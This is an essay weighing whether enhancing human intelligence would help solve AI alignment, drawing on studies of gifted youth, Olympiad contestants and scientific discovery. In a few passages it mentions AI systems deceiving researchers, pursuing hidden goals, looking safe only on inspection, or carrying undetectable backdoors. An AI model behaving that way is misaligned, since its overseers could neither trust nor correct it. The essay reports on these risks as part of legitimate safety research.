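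The failures might mean that even enhancement won't be enough. Another participant in the same discussion suggested that humans may still be unable to solve alignment after every reasonable boost, because the problem is intractable or because biology does not allow a large enough gain. Benson-Tilsen replied that this was plausible, though he still thinks the chances are significantly better with enhancement. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he lists being "just below some threshold" among the things that would make a field gain a lot from added brainpower. The threshold argument gives a reason to think that researchers are below a threshold, but no reason to think that they are *just* below it. The proposal works only if the safe minimum is out of reach for today's best people but within reach of enhanced ones.

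### Knowing when an answer is right

Yudkowsky and Soares worry at least as much about recognising a solution as about finding one, which is why they compare today's researchers with alchemists. On If Anyone Builds It, they write that alignment does not look fundamentally unsolvable to them. They also think that knowing how to turn lead into gold should feel different from merely believing that one knows, and that more careful and self-aware minds could overcome the human weakness of missing the difference. In their view, such minds would still make plenty of mistakes but would not be systematically overconfident in a new field.

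This is a separate argument from Dai's. A field could have plenty of good ideas and still fail because nobody could pick them out. Suppose researchers propose 100 solutions, of which two would work. Reviewers accept both of those and one in ten of the others. They end up with about 12 accepted proposals, each with about a one in six chance of working. For an accepted proposal to have a 95% chance, the reviewers could accept only about one in 900 bad proposals, an error rate nearly a hundred times lower.

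Independent checking can also improve judgement that much. If three panels each accept one in ten bad proposals, and their mistakes are independent, only one bad proposal in a thousand will get past all three. Science gets much of its reliability from this kind of repeated checking by fallible people. But alignment researchers may share wrong assumptions, and three panels that miss the same flaws are little better than one. Enhanced people would also need independent critics, especially if they grew up and trained together.

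Mathematicians can check each step of a proof, so they can trust a result without trusting the person who found it. Alignment researchers can't yet do this for the whole problem, because nobody has stated exactly what they would have to prove about a real AI system.

Einstein is the main example of someone who could find the right answer from little evidence. The essay *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* also credits him with working through very complex thought experiments without mistakes. It argues that he made key discoveries much faster than all other theoretical physicists combined because he was smarter than them in some respects.

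In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published an early version of general relativity with the wrong equations. Einstein devised an ingenious argument that equations of the right kind were impossible, and he believed it for about two years. The 1913 theory also failed a test he knew about. Mercury's orbit shifts by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory can explain, and the new theory accounted for only 18 of them. The version he finished in November 1915 accounted for all 43.

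Einstein corrected himself with very little evidence. But for two years he believed a clever argument for a false conclusion, which is the failure that Yudkowsky and Soares fear in alignment. He could check his theory against Mercury's orbit, while a team working on superintelligence might have no equivalent test. This supports their claim that even the most able people are unreliable without tests, but gives much less support to the hope that people somewhat more able than Einstein would be reliable.

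Greater intelligence may also do little to improve this kind of judgement. One participant in the discussion with Benson-Tilsen claimed to be much less smart than the leaders of all the AI companies, but better at reasoning about the danger from AI. This participant concluded that smarter people are only slightly more likely to reach correct views. Benson-Tilsen answered that people who reason well about the danger do so largely by listening to others who are smarter than them. He added that a quicker mind can examine more arguments, and that wisdom involves weighing many possibilities, which is itself hard mental work. He conceded that this was not a very strong reason. If good judgement depends so much on choosing whom to listen to, that is also a problem for the proposal, because choosing well is a different skill from solving hard problems.

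### Maxwell's equations and rockets

In another reply, made to Benson-Tilsen in 2025, a commenter accepted that alignment needs abler individuals than capabilities research does, but denied that this tells us much about which is harder for society. The commenter argued that Isaac Newton, James Clerk Maxwell (who worked out the equations of electromagnetism) and Claude Shannon (who founded information theory) probably needed more intelligence than the people who helped to invent decent steam engines or rockets, but that steam engines and rockets took far more hours of work. The commenter suspects that they also took more frustration and personal risk, which make a society less likely to solve a problem by a given date.

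The essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) puts rough numbers on this contrast. It starts from a diagram by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, which places alignment somewhere on a scale running from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to impossible. P versus NP is the question in computer science of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The essay estimates how many person-years of work the steam engine and Apollo took, and how many P versus NP had taken by the time of writing, and compares them with alignment.

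| Field | Person-years of work | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | about 200 years |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 years |
| P versus NP, unfinished | 3,000–6,000 | 55 years |
| AI safety and alignment, unfinished | 3,600–27,000 | 25 years |

The figures are very rough. The essay's author asked AI models to research and estimate them, and the models disagreed considerably about alignment, for reasons the author could not find. But the gap between Apollo and P versus NP is far too large to be explained by errors in the estimates. Apollo took at least 500 times as much work, yet a government could get it done by spending enough money. P versus NP is hard to speed up with money, because few people are qualified to work on it and it seems to need new kinds of mathematics.

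Enhancement targets problems of the second kind. It would do relatively little for a problem like Apollo, where the main shortage is trained people, whom a government can hire. Benson-Tilsen accepted the commenter's distinction and guessed that alignment is both kinds of problem. If he is right, a few enhanced people might supply the theory, but a large workforce would still have to turn it into working systems, so the plan would need more people, money and years than the discovery alone.

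### Alignment as engineering

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* concludes that alignment is harder than steam-engine safety and probably easier than Apollo. Its author guesses that 10–20% of the work is done. The essay's middle estimate is that this work has taken 10,000 person-years, so the total would be 50,000 to 100,000 if later work is as productive as earlier work. That would be a large project, but it would not require smarter-than-human thinkers.

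According to the essay, alignment resembles P versus NP only under two conditions. First, most current work is useless for controlling a superintelligence, or even misleading. Second, the solution depends on an abstract advance that very few people are working on, or that nobody has thought of. The author doubts both. In most fields, safety work is painstaking. Engineers add one precaution after another, study how each can fail and patch the holes until the result is safe enough. The author expects AI safety to be more like nuclear or air safety than like cryptography, where a single deep discovery can matter more.

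The author has become less worried over the past half-decade, mainly because of how language models have turned out and how much researchers have learned about aligning them. The advances the essay cites include results on how large networks learn, such as *grokking* and *double descent*. In grokking, a network that has only memorised its examples learns the general rule after much more training. In double descent, a network's errors on new data fall, rise, then fall again as the network grows. The essay compares this work to thermodynamics, the science of heat that engineers developed partly to understand steam engines.

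Thermodynamics fits both sides of the dispute. It was the kind of deep new theory that supporters of enhancement think alignment lacks. But the scientists who created it had ordinary human brains, and the essay estimates that they needed only 500 to 1,200 person-years, compared with at least 10,000 for inspecting boilers. The author accepts that alignment might still need a comparable theory that nobody has developed, and thinks the gap is most likely to be in controlling systems much smarter than humans.

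On that point the author argues that a mind can keep a motive that is simple enough for it to understand. The author has known since adolescence that evolution gave humans pleasure in love and family because these helped to spread their genes, and still doesn't want to be rid of those feelings. A superintelligence might likewise understand how its makers gave it its motives and be content to keep them. But the author also admits to caring only weakly about spreading genes as such. MIRI could cite this as an example of its own worry, that a mind can keep the motives it ended up with while caring little about the goal that produced them.

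Some machine-learning researchers reject the comparison with evolution altogether. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not make them want it directly. Nor could it correct a taste for ice cream, which did not exist yet. Developers, by contrast, train AI systems on a vast amount of human writing about values, and they can correct a bad habit when they see it. These researchers add that existing alignment methods have usually carried over to new kinds of AI system, as with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's answers and training makes highly rated ones more likely. MIRI would answer that developers correct only what they see, and that they may learn little about a system's motives from a good method for making it *behave* well.

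*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older forum essay, supports experiment, but with less optimism. It describes the AI companies' plan as using methods like human feedback for as long as they work, then getting AI systems to help with supervision and research. The essay finds this more promising than most purely theoretical work, because science usually advances by trial and error, but calls it embarrassing that nobody has a better plan.

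Karnofsky suggested that experiments might overcome the feedback problem if researchers could read an AI system's internal workings, because they might then see directly whether it was deceiving them or pursuing an unintended goal. He expected researchers to manage at least a basic version of this if they had several decades before AI could automate most research. If they had less than ten years, he put the chance at about 50%. He also thought the method could fail, because developers who keep rejecting systems that look dangerous inside may end up selecting systems that only look safe inside.

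A reliable tool for reading AI systems would change the argument for enhancement considerably. Benson-Tilsen's case for a high threshold relies on poor feedback, and such a tool would improve the feedback without making anyone smarter. Ordinary researchers could then make progress by trial and error on a problem that now seems to need exceptional foresight. Building the tool might itself take an important new idea, but it is a narrower task than solving alignment.

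Even on the engineering view, success is far from certain. The 10–20% figure is a personal judgement that assumes most of today's work will still be useful for a superintelligence, which is the point in dispute. The author also thinks the work is very unlikely to be finished in time, and proposes more than doubling the field's rate of growth and, if possible, delaying superintelligence.

### Haste and incentives

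A third group of critics thinks the main obstacle is how AI companies and governments behave. They argue that researchers already know many ways to reduce the danger, and that competition discourages companies from using them. Karnofsky does not go that far, but he thinks his hopes are much more likely to be realized if developers move cautiously than if they race.

He gives the example of an AI programmer, which developers could train either to write the code a particular human would have written or to write whatever code best achieves some goal, including code no human would have thought of. The first system has less room to develop dangerous ambitions, but the second will probably get more done. A company doesn't need new theory to choose the first. It only has to accept a weaker product while its competitors may be selling a stronger one.

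Benson-Tilsen replies that fixing society's incentives is also an intellectual problem. Nobody knows how to persuade nearly everyone not to build a superintelligence for a hundred years, and smarter people might find a way. He also argues that wisdom and better values, which some say the world needs more than intelligence, take hard thinking too.

But *HIA and X-risk part 2* gives reasons to think regulation may depend less on new ideas than AI research does. Campaigners already know how to explain the danger, and mostly need to do a lot of explaining. The public and politicians need time to take it in. Officials have other things to worry about, and companies lobby against regulation. A brilliant idea would not remove most of these obstacles.

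Yudkowsky and Soares agree that haste is a serious obstacle, so they want a halt first. They disagree with the critics about what would happen next. If today's researchers could solve alignment given 50 unhurried years, the halt would be enough, and enhancement could shorten it. Otherwise, a halt without enhancement would only postpone the danger.

### What would favour each view

Before the next, more capable generation of AI systems exists, researchers could write down their predictions of which alignment methods will still work on it and which will fail. If they were right several times in a row, that would favour the engineering view. If their methods kept failing in ways that nobody had predicted, that would suggest they lacked some basic understanding.

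Nuclear physics gives an example of such a prediction. Before Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942, it measured a series of smaller piles of uranium and graphite, none of which could sustain a chain reaction. The team used these measurements to work out how large a working pile would have to be, and the full-sized reactor behaved as expected. The team needed good theory as well as experiments, because it used the theory to decide what to measure. Alignment researchers have not agreed on a quantity they can measure in weak systems to predict when a strong one would become dangerous. If ordinary researchers found such a quantity, the case for enhancement would be much weaker.

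The field's growth is another test. If twice as many researchers solved problems about twice as fast, alignment would look more like rocketry, and money would be the obvious remedy. Slow progress despite rapid growth would fit Soares's claim that researchers do not stack. But it could also mean that the field had hired people faster than it could train them, so the test needs several years. It also needs some agreement on what counts as a solved problem.

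Comparing companies could provide evidence that haste is the problem. If companies that tested for longer and used more of the known precautions had far fewer failures, better use of existing knowledge would help a lot. A halt would be a stronger test, because the same researchers would have more time and less pressure. Rapid progress in the first ten years of a halt would suggest that researchers had mainly lacked time.

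The argument about self-knowledge is the easiest to test now, at least within the normal human range. Researchers in any field where ideas are eventually proven right or wrong could estimate how likely their own ideas are to work, and someone could compare these estimates with the results. Yudkowsky and Soares's hope would gain support if the most capable researchers were much better than others at judging their own ideas, especially on unfamiliar problems where feedback comes late. If they were only better at producing ideas, enhancement might give alignment more candidate solutions without making it much easier to tell which would work.

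## Do the most able people make discoveries that others miss?

If greater intelligence yields ideas that others miss, the most able people alive today should discover more than the merely able. Psychologists and economists have tested this by measuring people's ability in childhood or adolescence and checking decades later what they had achieved.

### Differences within the top 1%

The best-known project of this kind is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Its staff gave the SAT, an American university entrance exam, to 12- and 13-year-olds, most of whom had scored in the top 3% on an ordinary school test. Few had studied algebra, so the mathematics section mainly tested their reasoning. It was also hard enough to separate children who would all score near the maximum on a school test. Lubinski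 and Benbow point out in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (2006) that IQs in the top 1% run from about 137 to over 200, which is more than a third of the range.

*Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths* (Wai, Lubinski and Benbow, 2005) followed 1,243 boys and 732 girls from age 13 to 33 to see whether differences within that band matter. The quarter with the best maths scores averaged 620 out of 800, and the bottom quarter averaged 455. Twenty years later, the top quarter had more doctorates, patents and tenured posts at leading universities. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021), a review covering over 2,300 people, reports a similar comparison based on combined maths and verbal scores. After more than 25 years, 13.2% of the top quarter held a patent, compared with 4.8% of the bottom quarter and about 1%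 of American adults.

High scorers also get more education, which might explain their success. To test this, Park, Lubinski and Benbow compared people with the same highest degree in a group of 1,586 (*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, 2008). At each level (bachelor's, master's and doctorate), people with higher scores at age 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. The pattern also held after the researchers accounted for the university's standing.

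SMPY found 320 children who scored at a level that only one in 10,000 people their age would reach, and Duke University's talent search found 259. The table shows what both groups had done about three decades later.

| Accomplishment | SMPY group | Duke group | US population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 44% | 37% | under 2% |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 7.5% | 4.3% | not given |
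| At least one peer-reviewed publication | 24% | 39% | about 1% |
| At least one patent | 15% | 9% | 1% |

These rates are far above the ordinary ones, but less impressive beside those of the rest of the top 1%. The patent rates are close to the 13.2% in the top quarter of the broader group. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) followed up SMPY's first two groups at about age 50 and found that 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, almost the same as in the Duke group. The comparison is unfair to the one-in-10,000 groups, who were about ten years younger and included many children who had qualified on verbal ability alone. Still, these figures don't show a steep rise in achievement at the extreme of ability.

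More than nine in ten of these exceptionally able people did not become tenured researchers. Many went into medicine, law or business. SMPY also followed graduate students from the top 15 American science and engineering departments. By their mid-thirties, 26.6% of the graduate students had a patent, compared with 19% of the one-in-10,000 children who had qualified through their maths scores. The graduate students had already chosen technical careers, and that seems to have mattered at least as much as the difference in test scores.

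Which ability a test measures also matters. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman used a largely verbal IQ test to select about 1,500 bright Californian children. He rejected two boys who later won Nobel Prizes in physics, Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, who also modelled scientific output as eight hurdles. Lubinski and Benbow think that a maths test would have identified both, but that modern talent searches still miss about half of the children in the top 1% for spatial ability. An enhancement programme that used the wrong test could make the same mistake on a larger scale.

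### Mathematical Olympiads

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which teenagers try to solve six hard problems for up to 42 points. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced all 4,710 contestants from 1981 to 2000. Each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematical publications and 4.3% more citations in later life. A gap of 11 points, one standard deviation in this group, therefore corresponds to about a third more papers and 60% more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easy ones.

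The differences are much larger for the greatest achievements. A gold medallist was 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten best mathematics departments. That multiple rests on very few people, since only nine or ten contestants (0.2%) have won a Fields Medal. The larger difference also fits the invented example of the ordinary and abler thinkers, in which an advantage that hardly matters on simple problems becomes enormous on complex ones.

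A larger study, *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024), examined 2,125 people who won major science prizes between 2010 and 2023. About one in 56 gold medallists from the Mathematical Olympiad has won such a prize, compared with one in 862 graduates of Caltech, the most successful university in the study. But former contestants from the five main science Olympiads make up only 5% of the winners, partly because few of the older winners had a chance to enter.

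The link is also much stronger in some subjects than in others. Former Mathematical Olympiad contestants won 12.6% of the mathematics prizes. The researchers found one prizewinner who had competed in the Chemistry Olympiad and none who had competed in the Biology Olympiad, although the biology contest began only in 1990. The Olympiad results are encouraging for enhancement if alignment needs new mathematics, but less informative if alignment is more like biology, where progress depends on patient experiments and a good deal of luck.

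Agarwal and Gaule also found that contestants from poor countries published 34% less than contestants from rich countries with the same score. By their estimates, scoring about 13 points lower in the contest has an equally large effect. Children enhanced for intelligence would also need good teachers and good jobs.

### Evidence for a plateau

Many psychologists have believed that ability stops mattering above some level, often put at an IQ of 120. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) reviews the research on this "threshold hypothesis". It reports that several of the supporting studies were small and that their estimates of the threshold differed, while larger studies mostly found no threshold.

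The most careful supporting study is probably by Emanuel Jauk and colleagues (2013), who gave 297 adults an intelligence test and tasks such as thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects. Higher IQ went with more original ideas up to a threshold of about 120, which the researchers estimated from the data, and made little difference above that. But these tasks measured creative potential, and the researchers found no threshold when they asked the same people about their actual creative achievements.

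Earnings show a much larger plateau. Marc Keuschnigg and colleagues (2023) compared the wages of about 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on the army's entrance test. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off, and the best-paid 1% scored slightly lower than the men who earned just less than them. This is a reason not to use pay as a measure of ability. It is weak evidence about discovery, and the army's nine-point scale does not distinguish among roughly the top 4%.

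A better argument for the sceptics is that the overall relationship between tested ability and creative achievement is weak. Wai and Brown cite an analysis of many earlier studies in which the correlation was 0.16 in general and 0.19 for science. A correlation of 0.2 means that ability accounts for only 4% of the differences in achievement between people. Most of the studies relied on a questionnaire in which people listed their own achievements, so the true correlation is probably higher.

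Even a weak correlation between ability and achievement can matter at the extremes. Suppose both follow bell curves and their correlation is 0.2. A person at +4 SD in ability would be about nine times as likely as a randomly chosen person to be above +3 SD in achievement. The average IQ of everyone at that level of achievement would still be only about 110, because there are so many more people of ordinary ability. So exceptional intelligence can greatly improve the odds of creative achievement even if most creative people are not exceptionally intelligent.

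### Selection and extrapolation

Some biases in these studies make ability look more important than it is. SMPY gave its participants fast-paced courses and advice as well as studying them. Children with the best scores may have received more encouragement throughout their education. Olympiad scores partly reflect training, as Agarwal and Gaule acknowledge. Families who seek out talent searches and contests probably help their children in other ways too.

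Studies of established scientists have the opposite bias. If a physics department hires people who are either brilliant or extraordinarily hard-working, its less brilliant members will tend to be its hardest workers. IQ may then seem to make no difference to how much members of the department produce, even if it strongly affected who got hired. SMPY and the Olympiad studies largely avoid this problem because they chose people before anyone knew who would succeed.

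A bigger problem is how these studies measure success. Patents, papers and tenure show that someone did original work by the usual standards, but not how long the same discoveries would have taken without that person. A mathematician who proved ten theorems would look extremely productive in any of these studies, even if a rival would have proved each one a month later.

None of the samples include anyone beyond the present human range, so they can't show what happens there. A child who outscores 9,999 in 10,000 others is at about +3.7 SD. A forecast for people at +7 SD has to extend the trend by another 3.3 SD, which is almost the distance between an average person and that child. The effect of ability might keep growing, as the Fields Medal figures suggest, or fade, as the patent rates may suggest. The studies do establish that ability still matters at the top of the range researchers can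 measure.

### Would someone else have found it?

Historians can check whether a discovery depended on one person, because people sometimes make the same discovery independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton described 264 such cases that he and Elinor Barber had studied. Two people or groups had made the discovery in 179 of them, three in 51, and four or more in the other 34. Merton argued that multiple independent discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries appear solitary only because rivals gave up after reading the winner's paper.

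Merton still thought genius mattered. He found that the physicist Lord Kelvin made at least 32 discoveries that others also made independently. It took 30 other people, several of them great scientists, to make the same discoveries between them. On this account, a genius does the work of many lesser scientists and does it sooner, which could be enough for a problem with a deadline.

We also can't learn from a list of multiple discoveries how common solitary ones are. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued in 1979 that such counts look much like the result of chance. Merton's counts of discoveries made by two or three people are what we would expect if an average of about 0.85 people made each possible discovery in a given period. Under that assumption, two or more people would make 21% of the possible discoveries, one person would make 36%, and nobody would make the remaining 43%. Merton's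 list contains more discoveries with four or more finders than we would expect on this assumption, presumably because some ideas are much easier than others. So even if there are hundreds of multiple discoveries, many other discoveries could depend on one person, and many more could go unmade.

General relativity is the usual example of a discovery that depended on one person. David Hilbert, one of the greatest mathematicians of the time, was working on the same equations in November 1915, but he started only after Einstein had lectured on the unfinished theory in Göttingen that summer. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had his own theory of gravity by 1913, but it was wrong. From the 1950s, physicists including Richard Feynman and Steven Weinberg reached Einstein's theory another way, starting from the quantum theory of particles. This suggests physicists would have found the theory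 without Einstein within about 50 years. It might have taken longer, since Feynman and Weinberg already knew which theory they were looking for.

Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity were ahead of their time in another way. He presented them in 1865, but biologists made almost no use of them until 1900, when three botanists reported similar results within months of one another. Science gained very little from Mendel's 35-year head start. Enhanced researchers' discoveries could also go largely unused if nobody else was ready to understand or apply them.

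### When a star scientist dies

Economists can measure what one leading scientist contributes more cleanly by looking at what changes after an early death. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang did this in *Superstar Extinction* (2010) for 112 eminent scientists who died suddenly while still active. Their co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5–8% and did not recover. The loss was greatest among co-authors who worked on similar questions, and working in the same building mattered less. This suggests that the stars supplied ideas their colleagues could not easily get elsewhere.

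*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened to research fields after the early deaths of 452 leading life scientists. The scientists' collaborators published much less in the field, but outsiders who had never worked with them published a little over 8% more. These outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Few of the leading scientists had directly controlled journals or grants. Before the deaths, outsiders seem to have stayed away mainly because the leading scientist and their circle dominated the field's way of thinking.

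These scientists were included in the studies because of their reputations, grants and citations, and nobody knows their IQs. The results are still relevant to the proposal because enhanced researchers would probably become stars. Others might defer to them, and if a few brilliant people shared a mistake, they could keep the field from noticing it.

### Able people who have tried alignment

Several people who are exceptionally able by ordinary standards have already worked on alignment. No one has published their IQs, so this judgement is based on their achievements.

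Paul Christiano won a silver medal at the 2008 Mathematical Olympiad and trained in theoretical computer science. He was the lead author of a 2017 paper that helped establish reinforcement learning from human feedback, which AI companies came to use widely. He later turned to the more basic problem of how to get an AI system to report what it knows even when humans cannot check. In 2022, his Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions. It received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 for the best, but considered none a full solution.

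Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at MIRI, was lead author on *Logical Induction* (2016), with Benson-Tilsen and Soares among his co-authors. The paper gives a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. It is an elegant answer to an old question, but the method is far too slow to run in practice, and MIRI did not manage to build a solution to alignment on it.

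Shafi Goldwasser shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for her work on cryptography. In 2022 she and three colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model could hide a backdoor in it that no practical test would find. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson spent two years at OpenAI from 2022, where his main product was a way to mark AI-written text invisibly. This is useful against fraud but does not address how to control a superintelligence. Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build AI that explains the world without pursuing goals of its own.

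These people produced real advances, but none of them solved the problem. Supporters of enhancement can say that even this much ability is not enough, while sceptics can say that ability was never the main thing missing. There are too few cases to decide between these views. If each of ten such people had a 5% chance of finding the key idea, all ten would fail about 60% of the time. With a 20% chance each, all ten would fail about 11% of the time. Their record makes it unlikely that alignment is easy for very able people, but it is compatible with almost any view about how even more able people would do.

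Most of them also spent only a few years on the problem, and they chose questions that suited their existing skills. Yudkowsky predicted something like this in *AGI Ruin* (2022), writing that nobody should expect great alignment work from paying famous geniuses in other fields $5 million each. He thought they would not know where the real difficulties lie, and that neither they nor their funders could tell good work from bad. This raises a doubt about his hope for enhancement. If today's geniuses fail because they cannot see which problems matter, enhanced people will need to be better at seeing this, and a higher IQ may not be enough.

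### Intelligence and judgement

The psychologist Keith Stanovich has spent decades measuring the difference between intelligence and rationality, which he defines as forming beliefs that fit the evidence and making choices that serve one's goals. He argues that IQ tests measure how well people can reason when told to, but largely do not measure whether people notice when they need to.

In one experiment by Keith Stanovich and Richard West, some American students read about a German car that was far more likely than a normal family car to kill people in other vehicles, and about 78% of them wanted to ban it from American roads. Others read that the car was an American model on sale in Germany, and only about 51% thought Germany should ban it. Students with higher SAT scores were just as biased. Stanovich calls this "myside bias", the habit of judging evidence by whether it favours one's own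 side, and his studies have repeatedly found that it has almost no relation to intelligence.

In a 2012 study, West, Meserve and Stanovich tested whether people see their own biases. Nearly everyone thinks other people are more biased than they are themselves. The students who did better on cognitive tests showed this blind spot at least as strongly as the rest, and they were not much less biased on the classic problems in the study. This is the most direct evidence against the hope that smarter people will catch themselves rationalising, though the participants were ordinary students, nowhere near Einstein's level.

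Other results are more favourable to enhancement. *The Rationality Quotient* (2016), by Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak, combined many tasks into one long test of rational thinking, and total scores correlated at about 0.7 with cognitive ability. More intelligent people do much better at reasoning about probability and evaluating scientific evidence, for example. If that relationship held far above the normal range, raising intelligence by 4 SD would raise overall rationality by nearly 3 SD. It might barely reduce myside bias, though, which is probably the more relevant weakness for a researcher with a favourite theory and no experiment to test it.

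Benson-Tilsen accepts part of this. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* he lists traits that matter more in alignment than in ordinary technical research and are less closely tied to IQ. They include patience, the humility to look for flaws in one's own ideas, and "security mindset", the habit of asking how a design could go wrong. If success requires several such traits at once, extra intelligence will be partly wasted on people who lack them.

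### The millions who already have high IQs

In 2026 Wei Dai used a similar point against enhancement, in a comment on the same essay. Assuming his own IQ is 145, he estimated that about 11 million living people have a higher one. Almost none of them are trying to reduce the danger from AI. He named Terence Tao, a Fields Medallist and one of SMPY's most exceptional participants. Dai wrote that ten years earlier, one could have explained this by saying that these people had never thought about AI. Since they have now heard of it, he concluded that "strategic competence", the ability to see which problems matter most and act accordingly, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. He also cited how long it took anyone to write down some very obvious strategic arguments. In his view, enhancement would do little for humanity's main weakness and could create harder strategic problems.

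Another commenter objected that the figure of 11 million assumes a world average IQ of 100, when test publishers set that average in rich and healthy countries. With a world average of 90, the same calculation gives about one million. Dai then had AI models make country-by-country estimates, one of which came to 7.5 million. The data behind such estimates are poor, partly because testers in some countries may have sampled mainly from prosperous cities.

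The objection does not depend much on exactly how many people have IQs above 145. A 2025 estimate put the number of people working full time on AI safety at about 1,100. Even if all of them had IQs above 145, they would be only about one in 900 of the people with IQs that high, by the smallest estimate.

Even if few very intelligent people work on AI safety, they may still be much more likely to do so than other people. If, as a guess, only 100 of those 1,100 people have an IQ above 145, and a million people worldwide do, then one in 10,000 of that group works on AI safety, compared with about one in 8 million of everyone else. That would make them roughly 800 times as likely to work on the problem. With 11 million people above 145, the ratio would still be about 75. Much of that gap surely comes from education and hiring rather than from better judgement. Some of the millions may also have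 considered the danger and concluded that it is small, or that they could not help. Dai counts their absence as a failure of competence because he thinks the danger is serious.

A million enhanced people would still supply only 100 AI safety researchers if one in 10,000 chose to work in the field.

Benson-Tilsen tentatively answered that strategic competence is one of several rare abilities that require both high intelligence and other traits nobody has identified. His other examples are solving deep philosophical problems, understanding very different people and organising large groups. He thinks a higher IQ helps people who have those traits achieve much more, and that people who lack them can compensate with intelligence, but only inefficiently and with the right ideas to guide them. He concludes that enhancement would still be very valuable, and that it is also important to learn how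 to strengthen the other traits and to give enhanced children a good intellectual environment. He gives little weight to Dai's estimate of his own IQ because he does not know how to evaluate such reports.

This answer fits the evidence at least as well as Dai's, but it changes what an enhancement programme would have to achieve. Suppose one person in 1,000 has the unidentified traits, regardless of IQ. A million people with IQs above 145 would include about 1,000 with those traits, and doubling the number above 145 would add another 1,000. But if a programme made 30 people far more intelligent than anyone alive, the chance that any of them had the traits would be about 3%. A programme that enhanced adults could choose people who had already shown good judgement. Because an embryo programme could not do this, it would need to produce a great many children.

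## How much smarter would they have to be?

Estimates of the ability needed to solve alignment range from what many researchers already have to far beyond any human. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, argued in 2013 that people with ordinary technical talent could probably solve the problem given enough time. At the other extreme, the critical essay *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) interprets the plan as creating a successor species whose IQs might reach the 300s or higher. An IQ of 300 is about 13 standard deviations above the mean. Supporters mostly call for a level of ability between these extremes.

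| Who | Ability needed | People and time |
|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser (2013) | IQ 130–170 (+2 to +4.7 SD) | a research field, 50–150 years |
| A commenter (2026) | 20–30 points above today's average | society as a whole |
| Wei Dai (2011, 2012) | von Neumann's level, or IQ 180 and above (+5.3 SD) | many people; 100,000 in one version |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann | a large number, years or decades |
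| Benson-Tilsen (2024) | +7 SD (IQ 205) | many people, some decades |

### What the estimates are based on

Benson-Tilsen judges the problem too hard for the current population and bases his target on how rare very high intelligence is. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* puts about one person in a billion above +6 SD and about one in a trillion above +7 SD, and sets a goal of many people at +7 SD. On the bell curve, about eight of the world's 8.2 billion people are above +6 SD, and there is only a 1% chance that anyone is above +7 SD.

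This identifies a level that nobody has tried, but it does not show that the level would be enough, because the calculation includes nothing about alignment. If the world had 8 trillion people, about ten would be above +7 SD, and the same reasoning would move the target to +8 SD, even though alignment would be no harder.

The reasoning does not show that +6 SD is too low either. Only about 1,100 people work full time on AI safety. Even if each of the eight people above +6 SD were 10,000 times as likely as anyone else to do this work, there would be only about a 1% chance that any of them did. So nobody has tried a team at +6 SD. Benson-Tilsen stops at +7 SD because he thinks going further would add unnecessary risk to the process that creates a human being.

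Yudkowsky and Soares describe the ability they want by what people could do with it. On If Anyone Builds It, they call one or two steps beyond Einstein a "modest" improvement, but they don't define a step. If Einstein was at +6 SD and a step is one SD, they are asking for +7 or +8 SD, which is close to Benson-Tilsen's target. When asked online how enhanced people would solve alignment, Yudkowsky replied that they could do it however they liked, once they had stopped counting on things that sometimes fail. He added that any group that still needed his hints should "wait and augment harder".

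Under this standard, nobody needs to choose the right IQ in advance. A group that fell short could keep working on enhancement. But its members would have to recognise that they had fallen short, which requires some of the self-knowledge they were supposed to gain.

Dai based the level of intelligence he proposed on what he thought biologists could copy. His 2011 essay *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* proposed using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people at von Neumann's level. One reader asked for evidence that such people would be much closer to building a safe superintelligence than merely clever people are. Dai offered none, but replied that if the task was beyond them, they would probably realise it and look for a less direct route, such as creating even abler minds.

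Dai described that route in *Modest Superintelligences* the next year. The first stage is 100,000 clones of people as able as von Neumann, educated from birth to work together. They would develop the second stage, ten billion emulations of von Neumann's brain, each running at ten times human speed. He put the cost of the first stage at about $100 billion, assuming $10 million per clone. But $100 billion would pay for only 10,000 clones, the number he used in the discussion that followed, and 100,000 would cost $1 trillion.

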